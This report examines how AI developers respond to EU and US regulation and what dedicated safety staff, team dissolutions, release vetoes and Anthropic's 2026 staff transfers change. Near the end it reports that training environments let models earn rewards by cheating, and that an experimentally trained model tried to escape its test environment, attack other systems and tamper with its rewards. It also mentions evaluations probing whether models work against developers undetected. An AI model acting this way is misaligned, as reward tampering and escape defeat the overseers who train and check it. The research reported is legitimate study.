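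### How developers prepared for the European rules

EU lawmakers have postponed one part of the AI Act, the union's main law on AI, while another part has become enforceable. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, will apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up their authorities. The new dates don't depend on when the standards are ready, so companies know when the duties start but may still not know how to meet them.

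Companies that had waited to comply benefited from the delay. The law also encourages early launches, because a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties in most cases unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A company in doubt might therefore launch sooner and postpone its compliance work. For most AI developers, though, the rules on general-purpose models matter more than these duties, which fall largely on whoever sells the hiring or credit system.

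Lawmakers did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most advanced models also have safety duties. The Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

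To help developers decide how to comply, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways. The same source lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

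Many companies that weren't sure how to comply adopted the same text, several within days of one another, which seems to support Oliver, DiMaggio and Powell. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported Google's announcement on 30 July and added xAI's a day later. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* asked existing developers to sign before 1 August, although it set no deadline. That request could explain the timing even if no company copied another.

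Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Bertuzzi also reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, noted that the Commission had announced stricter checks for companies that did not sign. A developer might sign for these reasons even if it were certain how to comply without signing.

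Imitation is a weaker explanation for the companies that held back. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, and it still didn't when its competitors did. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that companies that decline to sign don't get the code's legal certainty, so xAI gave up that benefit for the other two chapters. Both companies seem to have decided for themselves. Meta's refusal would also fit the argument by George and colleagues if its managers saw the code mainly as a threat to revenue, but their view isn't public.

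A company's signature also doesn't show that it has adopted a safeguard. Mistral signed all three chapters, including the safety chapter, which asks developers of the most advanced models to put a safety framework in place, but the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Mistral in 2026. This doesn't prove that Mistral broke its word, because the chapter may not cover its models and it could have a framework that it hasn't published.

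*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained how its work matched the code only two days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The work may well have been older, because a company has little reason to publicise its compliance before anyone can enforce the rules. Still, the timing suggests that the enforcement date mattered more to OpenAI's public account of its compliance than the start of the duties a year earlier.

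On 24 August 2026 the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests showed that it now expected developers to have checked which duties applied to them, drafted their documents and either signed the code or met its standards another way. Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office, so he has direct knowledge but also a commercial interest in telling them to prepare.

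Parts of the code remained unclear to the people who had to follow it. One section requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that risk management works. In October 2026, more than a year after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identified this section as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification and offered a detailed checklist. Like the employers Edelman studied, developers had to follow unclear rules. A developer can assign all four responsibilities without giving anyone the power to stop a launch, although the code also requires it to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

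Enforcement could close that gap if officials ask about results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, including how they had changed their practices in response. The newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute publishes, also describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. They complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

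Being caught unprepared is far more expensive under the European ban on sexual images than in California, where the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Breaching the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, which would be as much as $1.4 billion for a company with $20 billion in revenue. William Fry reads the law as requiring measures that reliably prevent such images, so usage terms that forbid them would probably not be enough on their own.

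### State laws and the fight over federal pre-emption

American developers are less sure which rules will last. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law for developers of advanced models, is due to follow on 1 January 2027. Once California's date was certain, Anthropic prepared the separate compliance framework that Gallagher criticised as thin, without waiting for Congress to act.

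In Colorado, resistance worked better than early compliance. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. Any company that had paid for that testing only because of the old law had wasted its money, a risk that gives companies a reason to wait when rules are uncertain.

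Other attempts to stop state laws failed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also reports the association's claim that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, a figure based on the association's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. If that share is typical, a developer that prepared for every bill would mostly be preparing for rules that never become law.

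Whether federal law will pre-empt, or override, state AI laws has been an open question since at least July 2025. That month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some conflicting state laws, but EPIC disputes that the agency has this power.

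In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A numerical threshold like this reduces effect uncertainty because a developer can count its operations and see whether the bill would apply.

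Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the federal bill to override only state laws that are weaker than it, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Under the July version, a company that prepared for a strict new state rule on audits might have seen the rule overridden. The new version would keep the stricter state rule, so early preparation is less likely to be wasted and developers have less reason to wait.

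State governments are pressing for the same outcome. In November the National Governors Association asked for a national framework that would leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). At a debate, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to any three-year ban on new state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to reintroduce a bill requiring published safety protocols and incident reports.

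Matt Schruers, who leads the computer industry's association, replied that the current mix of laws itself creates uncertainty. He gave the example of laws that require a service to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data it could use to do so. States may also define AI products differently. The complaint is reasonable, and the problem affects small companies most because they can't afford lawyers in every state. But it is an argument for any national law, including one as strict as the strictest state's. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to write that kind of law.

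Developers and their lobbyists tried to influence which rules would apply by suing, opposing bills or asking for a single national standard. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive called for binding federal rules. These actions don't show whether developers also delayed safety work while the rules were unsettled, because outsiders can see a company oppose a state law but not its private preparations to comply with it.

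### An experiment with managers

The most direct experiment on how companies react to AI regulation predates ChatGPT and concerns companies that use AI. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2022), Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States. They randomly assigned managers to read about a possible general AI law, rules from an agency in their own industry, existing law that applied to AI, or data privacy law. A control group read nothing about regulation.

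All four texts made managers attach more importance to AI safety, but none made them more concerned about job losses. All four also reduced the number of business processes in which managers planned to use AI over the following year. The researchers' own account, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* (Brookings), adds that this trade-off between safety and adoption was stronger in small companies and didn't appear in the automotive and transport industries.

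The managers also divided up a hypothetical AI budget. After reading about general, agency or existing rules, they set aside two to three percentage points more for developing an AI strategy, taking the money mostly from staff training and buying AI products. They also planned to hire more managers, but not more workers of any other kind. This looks somewhat like the response Edelman described, in which organisations respond to vague law by creating offices and plans. A strategy can still lead to real changes, but the survey didn't follow the companies to find out whether it did.

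The experiment supports both sides of the theoretical dispute. Managers took safety more seriously, as those who expect conformity would predict, but they also became more hesitant, as investment theory predicts. However, the experiment measured intentions rather than behaviour, and it didn't measure how uncertain the managers felt. Even a reminder of existing law reduced their plans to use AI, so they may have been reacting to the thought of legal trouble rather than to doubt about future rules.

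The study is more informative about AI developers' customers than about the developers themselves. A business that hesitates to buy after reading about liability may first ask for test results or a contract clause. Vague law could therefore increase the demands on developers even if it doesn't directly change their behavior.

### Which uncertainty goes with which response

Uncertainty about state law is most clearly associated with efforts to change it. xAI sued Colorado, and industry lobbyists fought over pre-emption, while the outcome was still open. The calculation of whether to wait leaves out such efforts because it treats the chance of a rule as fixed. A large developer can try to lower that chance, which may cost less than preparing for the rule.

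Response uncertainty is associated with developers adopting shared standards. Most developers that had to comply with the EU's rules but didn't know how signed a code that told them. This is the best evidence for conformity, but it is weaker because the Commission had asked for early signatures and signatories were promised lighter treatment. Where a standard leaves terms undefined, as the code did with its four responsibilities, Edelman's argument implies that companies will create new roles and documents. Researchers would need better access to companies' decisions to tell whether these have any effect.

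Effect uncertainty is the type with the least evidence of how developers respond. A developer that can't tell whether a law covers its product might ask for clearer definitions, as Schruers did, or might restrict the product as a precaution. Outsiders could rarely tell such a restriction from an ordinary business decision.

All of these associations come from a small number of companies, most of which faced more than one kind of uncertainty at once, and nobody measured how uncertain their managers were. The legal changes of 2026 make a better test possible. Colorado removed requirements that companies had expected, and the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, so a researcher with access to internal budgets could check whether companies stopped work they had already begun. If they did, they had been doing the work because they expected the rules. If they continued, they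 probably had other reasons, such as customers who wanted the work or managers who believed in it.

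## What do dedicated safety staff change?

Dedicated safety staff work on safety permanently, unlike engineers whom a company moves to safety work for a few months. In other industries, companies that made someone responsible for an issue generally did more about it. AI developers employ several hundred safety specialists, but many seem to have little say over launches, and hiring a team for one risk may leave nobody to argue for other demands. Anthropic twice moved staff from other work to safety in 2026, which suggests that its dedicated teams were too small for what it was trying to do.

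### One request inside a company

The gun-violence prosecutors asked ten companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms. A developer's safety staff could do four things with that request.

Dedicated safety staff could notice and interpret demands for safety measures. A letter from prosecutors probably goes to the legal department, which may see it as a question of liability. A specialist in misuse might see it as a problem of detecting a few dangerous conversations among millions. The company will look for different solutions depending on which interpretation it accepts.

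Dedicated safety staff could argue for the review, since somebody has to persuade managers that it is worth the money and the loss of users. They could also carry it out by writing the criteria for a serious threat, training software to flag possible threats and reading what it flags.

Finally, safety staff could handle outside demands themselves, so that the product teams never have to change anything. They meet the prosecutors, publish a firearms policy and answer follow-up questions. This is often evasion, but a company that receives twenty letters may do more for safety if a few people answer them while the engineers finish one difficult job.

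In terms of Durand and colleagues' model, staff who interpret a demand or argue for it affect the company's willingness to respond, and staff who carry it out affect its ability to do so. Staff who absorb a demand produce a symbolic response, even if they are sincere.

### Specialists in other industries

Frances Milliken, who distinguished the three kinds of uncertainty, also studied how specialists interpret demands. In *Explaining Organizational Responsiveness to Work-Family Issues* (1998), Milliken, Martins and Morgan surveyed human resource executives about issues such as childcare and flexible hours. Companies did more when the executive believed these issues would affect the company's performance. But the survey can't show whether this belief came before the company's action. An executive who already runs a childcare programme has a reason to believe that it helps performance.

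In *Organizational Responses to Environmental Demands*, Delmas and Toffel (2008) used a survey and public records for nearly 500 industrial facilities to study which departments outside pressure reaches. Where the legal department was influential, facilities paid more attention to regulators, local communities and campaigners, and were more likely to join government environmental programmes. Where marketing was influential, facilities paid more attention to customers and were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Facilities under similar pressure responded differently depending on which department had influence at head office.

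If AI developers work the same way, those with influential lawyers will be the most responsive to the prosecutors' letter, and those with influential sales teams will be the most responsive to a business customer's request. An influential safety department would probably favour the outsiders it deals with most, such as researchers, evaluators and government testing institutes.

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) came closest to testing whether assigning responsibility changes an outcome. They matched federal workforce data from 1971 to 2002 on 708 private workplaces with a survey of each employer's diversity programmes. Training and evaluating managers did least to increase the share of women and Black employees in management, and mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest gains came where employers had made someone responsible, through an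 affirmative action plan, a committee or full-time diversity staff. The other programmes also worked better in those workplaces.

The study followed the same workplaces over time, so lasting differences in employers' commitment can't explain the result. But some employers may have become more committed in the same year they hired a diversity manager, and that could explain it.

*Chief Sustainability Officers and Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility* (Fu, Tang and Chen, 2020) found a similar link at executive level. Large listed American companies with a chief sustainability officer engaged in more socially responsible activities and fewer irresponsible ones than those without, and the link with irresponsible activities was stronger. This difference matters because a new officer can start a charitable programme alone, but usually needs other departments to change before harmful conduct falls.

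These studies measured outcomes that outsiders could count, such as the number of women in management. A manager responsible for such a figure can't easily hide failure. Nobody outside a chatbot company knows how many threats its reviewers missed, so making someone responsible for that number may achieve less.

### Research on responsible AI work

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The early studies mostly describe individual advocates who tested for bias or documented models on their own initiative. One found that employers had told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" when they could have been looking for harmful bias. From 2023, the studies more often describe specialist jobs and established procedures. Some companies count good documentation towards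 an employee's performance targets, which gives people a reason to keep doing this laborious work.

The review also gives examples of staff who interpret demands. User-experience researchers turned what users told them about language models into specific requests for engineers, and programme managers coordinated transparency work across departments. A misuse specialist might interpret the prosecutors' demands in much the same way.

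However, pressure doesn't always lead companies to create specialist roles. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where laws already covered privacy and discrimination, companies often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. This is decoupling, as in the diversity study, where some workplaces had a programme but nobody responsible for it.

The review is better evidence about how the work is organised than about what it achieves. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Much of the research concerns fairness, explainability and documentation, and most of it covers companies other than the leading AI developers. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they have inside knowledge of the industry but are not independent of it.

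Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, is more pessimistic about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. "Ethics suppression" means that a company keeps its ethics staff, principles and review procedures, but they lose influence over decisions as competition intensifies. Reviewers have less time before each launch, several departments share responsibility, and staff can advise but not veto. Unlike ethics washing, ethics suppression doesn't require a company to try to mislead outsiders.

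The mechanism is plausible, but the study can't show how common it is. Frimpong chose companies with known controversies, coded public documents alone, interviewed nobody and did not compare the companies with developers under less competitive pressure. The study found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treats the company as evidence that even well-developed governance is at risk. Because the framework can count both conflict and its absence as support, it needs a stricter test, such as whether ethics staff at a company won fewer disputes after a rival's major release.

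### How many safety staff do developers have?

Nobody publishes a consistent count of dedicated safety staff at AI developers. The best-known estimate comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who called it rough in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

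On these figures, Anthropic had fewer safety staff than OpenAI, yet it scored higher in the AI Safety Index four months later. Anthropic is a smaller company, so safety staff may have made up a larger share of its workforce. A safety staff of two or three people could hardly answer the demands xAI received in the first three days of December 2026, let alone act on them.

Mentat objects that the estimate doesn't define safety work. A count of full-time specialists leaves out an engineer who spends one day a week on safeguards, and may leave out whole departments. In July 2026 Anthropic was hiring 32 specialists to prevent misuse of its models for nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and fraud, according to OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). The work of such specialists is much closer to the prosecutors' concerns than research on whether a model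 is deceptive, so a count that covers only research would miss the staff most likely to handle the letter.

Job titles also reveal little about what staff do for outsiders. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* is more useful because it matches promises with teams. For example, Anthropic's Safeguards team works with outside experts to test how well the company's policies hold up on particular topics. Regulators, users and investors who know which team is responsible can at least ask that team for results.

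### The teams OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI has dissolved at least three teams with safety-related missions since 2024. It launched the Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both leaders left, and said it would spread the work across its research groups. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over alignment but left for Anthropic within three months.

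OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI that matches human abilities. Its members moved to other teams. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and made that team's leader, Josh Achiam, its "chief futurist".

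OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. HK01's *OpenAI安全主管辭職｜怒斥公司文化徹底崩壞 倡核電級管制大模型*, a polemical account, claims that the team never got it and that product launches took priority whenever computing power ran short. Leike did say when he left that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman has explained the departures of safety researchers differently, telling the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit with a lot of this traditional A.I.-safety stuff", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

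Spreading safety specialists across a company may help, because a researcher who sits with the engineers training a model may hear of a problem weeks before a separate team would. Olson estimates that OpenAI still had about 200 safety staff in March 2026, after all three teams had gone. But the diversity study suggests that it matters who became responsible for the old team's goal. Schulman was responsible for alignment until he left. Nobody seems to have clearly taken over the AGI Readiness team's goal, and its former members would presumably have put their other work first.

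### Who can stop a release?

Safety staff who argue for a demand have much more influence if they can delay a launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

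OpenAI's board committee has the clearest veto. Delaware's conditions for the company's 2025 restructuring confirmed that the committee can require safety measures and halt a release. The Safety Advisory Group is weaker because the company's leaders can override it, as the AI Safety Index reviewers complained. The strongest formal power therefore belongs to part-time directors, who depend on staff and managers to tell them when something is wrong.

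Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Kaplan became the officer in October 2024. He later defended dropping the pledge to pause, which shows how hard it is for one person to represent both safety and the company's competitive position.

Even a formal veto is weaker when it comes late. According to a press profile shared on Readwise, the question of slowing down came up at Anthropic days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, while Amodei was closing a multibillion-dollar investment round. A review at each stage of development, like OpenAI's, should help, because an objection is easier to act on before customers and investors expect a launch.

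Staff can also influence decisions informally. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, although the company hasn't said who made the decision. But David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

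HK01 describes Robinson as the man at the last brake before every launch. That probably overstates his job, since the person who writes a safety report explains a decision but doesn't necessarily make it. *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, from Asianet Newsable, reports his complaint that OpenAI's culture relies on finding problems after release, which "guarantees periodic failures". He wanted developers to add layers of protection, as nuclear plants and airports do, and to hire people who have run such systems.

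OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers shortly before Robinson's essay appeared. ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* reported that the company accused them of sharing sensitive information with outside security experts. HK01 claims that the dismissals drove Robinson to leave, but according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), TechCrunch reported no connection. In response to the criticism, OpenAI said it keeps tightening its safeguards and doesn't hesitate to delay a launch. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they may make other employees more careful about whom they tell about problems, and regulators, users and investors often depend on what employees tell them.

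Outside evaluators don't face dismissal the way employees do. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is placing six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models could work against their developers without being detected. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The published terms let Apollo warn the public but not stop a launch, and its team can't follow up after it leaves.

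### Borrowed staff in 2026

A developer can also add safety capacity by moving people from other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains that in early April 2026 the company's security team began directing a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of training models, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could go back, and most had done so by early summer.

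Anthropic had about 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), so the 150 engineers were at most about 6.5% of a growing company. There were nearly as many of them as full-time safety staff in Olson's count for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, although the two figures cover different kinds of work. Three months of the engineers' time would come to roughly 1,900 staff-weeks, compared with 100 for the hypothetical safety team in the earlier capacity example.

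The second transfer accompanied the training delay of 30 November. By then Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others were following, including some senior team leaders. The presence of senior staff may matter more than the number of people moved, because they can settle disputes with product teams that a junior reviewer would lose.

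OpenAI has described its effort more in terms of computing power than people, citing, for example, a 20% overhead for its August monitoring. Constantin (2026) also reported this figure in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. According to an unconfirmed figure attributed to Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, 5 to 10% of computing power moved to safety. Neither number is directly comparable to the 20% promised to the Superalignment team, which was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured. But monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs, so it is a more lasting commitment than lending engineers temporarily.

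### What the transfers reveal about earlier capacity

Anthropic's own account suggests that its standing teams had fallen behind. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. By the spring, checks on training environments, the simulated tasks from which models learn, were also "under strain". Staff were producing environments faster than reviewers could vet them, and many environments had flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use.

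A temporary transfer doesn't prove neglect, however. Much of the security work, such as retiring old systems and blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters, only had to be done once, so it would make little sense to employ 150 people permanently for it. Some of the flaws had also only recently been found, so a larger team in 2025 couldn't have fixed them. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Amodei said that AI tools were finding problems on this scale across the industry.

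Vetting training environments is different because each new batch has to be checked. Borrowed staff can clear a backlog, but it will build up again unless the company keeps more reviewers, makes the checks more efficient or produces fewer environments. Anthropic rebuilt its review process, which may be enough to prevent another backlog. The second transfer, less than eight months after the first began, suggests that Anthropic still needed extra people, though it had raised its standards in the meantime.

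The spring effort also missed the evaluations that outside companies ran on Anthropic's models. This was a serious gap, since the three break-ins disclosed in July happened in one such company's test environment. Anthropic had mostly checked a sample of the records afterwards, and it began the investigation that found the break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Extra engineers can carry out work that somebody has identified, but they won't necessarily notice what everyone else has overlooked.

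Permanent staff still made the transfer possible. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported in the spring of 2025 that the company planned to build an in-house security team and set up an executive risk council. A year later, a security team could tell 150 engineers what to work on and when they had finished. A developer with two or three safety specialists could move just as many engineers, but would struggle to direct them. In its published safety roadmap, Anthropic expects many of its goals to need company-wide efforts, so it seems to plan on a core of specialists who call on other staff.

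### Does more staff mean more responsiveness?

Evidence from other industries suggests that dedicated staff change how companies respond, but companies that care more about an issue also hire more people to work on it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and they would probably have responded to many safety demands even with a smaller team. Anthropic moved the engineers in April, before the July incidents and the autumn letters, so its leaders' concern could explain both the size of the security team and the effort that followed.

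A better test would use staffing changes that don't reflect a change in the company's attitude. The EU's code of practice asks developers to assign responsibility for risk, so a researcher could compare companies that already had staff responsible for risk with those that appointed them because of the code. Sudden resignations might also help. If a company's responses got worse on a specialist's subject after the specialist left, but not on other subjects, the specialist was probably making a difference.

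Critics also argue that safety staff may be there mainly for show. A contributor to a 2024 online debate, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, suggested that safety staff risk playing "close to a ceremonial role" because they can't keep up with the growth of the models. Another post in the debate, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that developers use safety work to seem careful, attract idealistic recruits and avoid stricter rules. Neither gives evidence of how often this happens, but the Superalignment team's missing computing power is the kind of case these critics have in mind.

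Anthropic has published some evidence that removing flawed training environments changes how a model behaves, which suggests the work is not only for show. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments of the kind its reviewers try to remove. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly.

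The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit, because without reviewers a model would have trained on a mixture of good and flawed environments. The company also ran the study itself. The reviewers contributed to the problem, since they sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

A simple way to tell whether safety staff have influence or are only for show is to look for something they stopped or changed at a loss to the company. The April freeze and the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra qualify. Even a careful published safety report doesn't, because the company could have released the same model without it.

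The objection with the most practical consequences is that specialists may favour some demands over others. Deng and colleagues describe a survey in which AI practitioners put more weight on fairness, while the general public was more likely to put safety and privacy first. Even well-meaning staff can have different priorities from the people they are supposed to protect. In Anthropic's spring effort, product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and researchers moved to safeguards and security. In the autumn, staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Of these areas, only safeguards clearly covers the misuse that concerns the prosecutors.

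Anthropic and OpenAI both did better on current harms than on existential safety in the AI Safety Index, so its grades don't show such a bias. But existential safety is a harder subject, and the grades don't show which demands the staff chose to work on. OpenAI's failures with parental alerts came while it was spending heavily on containing its models. A developer that wanted to respond to both kinds of demand could make a named person responsible for those about teenagers or guns, and let that person call on engineers as Anthropic's security team did in April.
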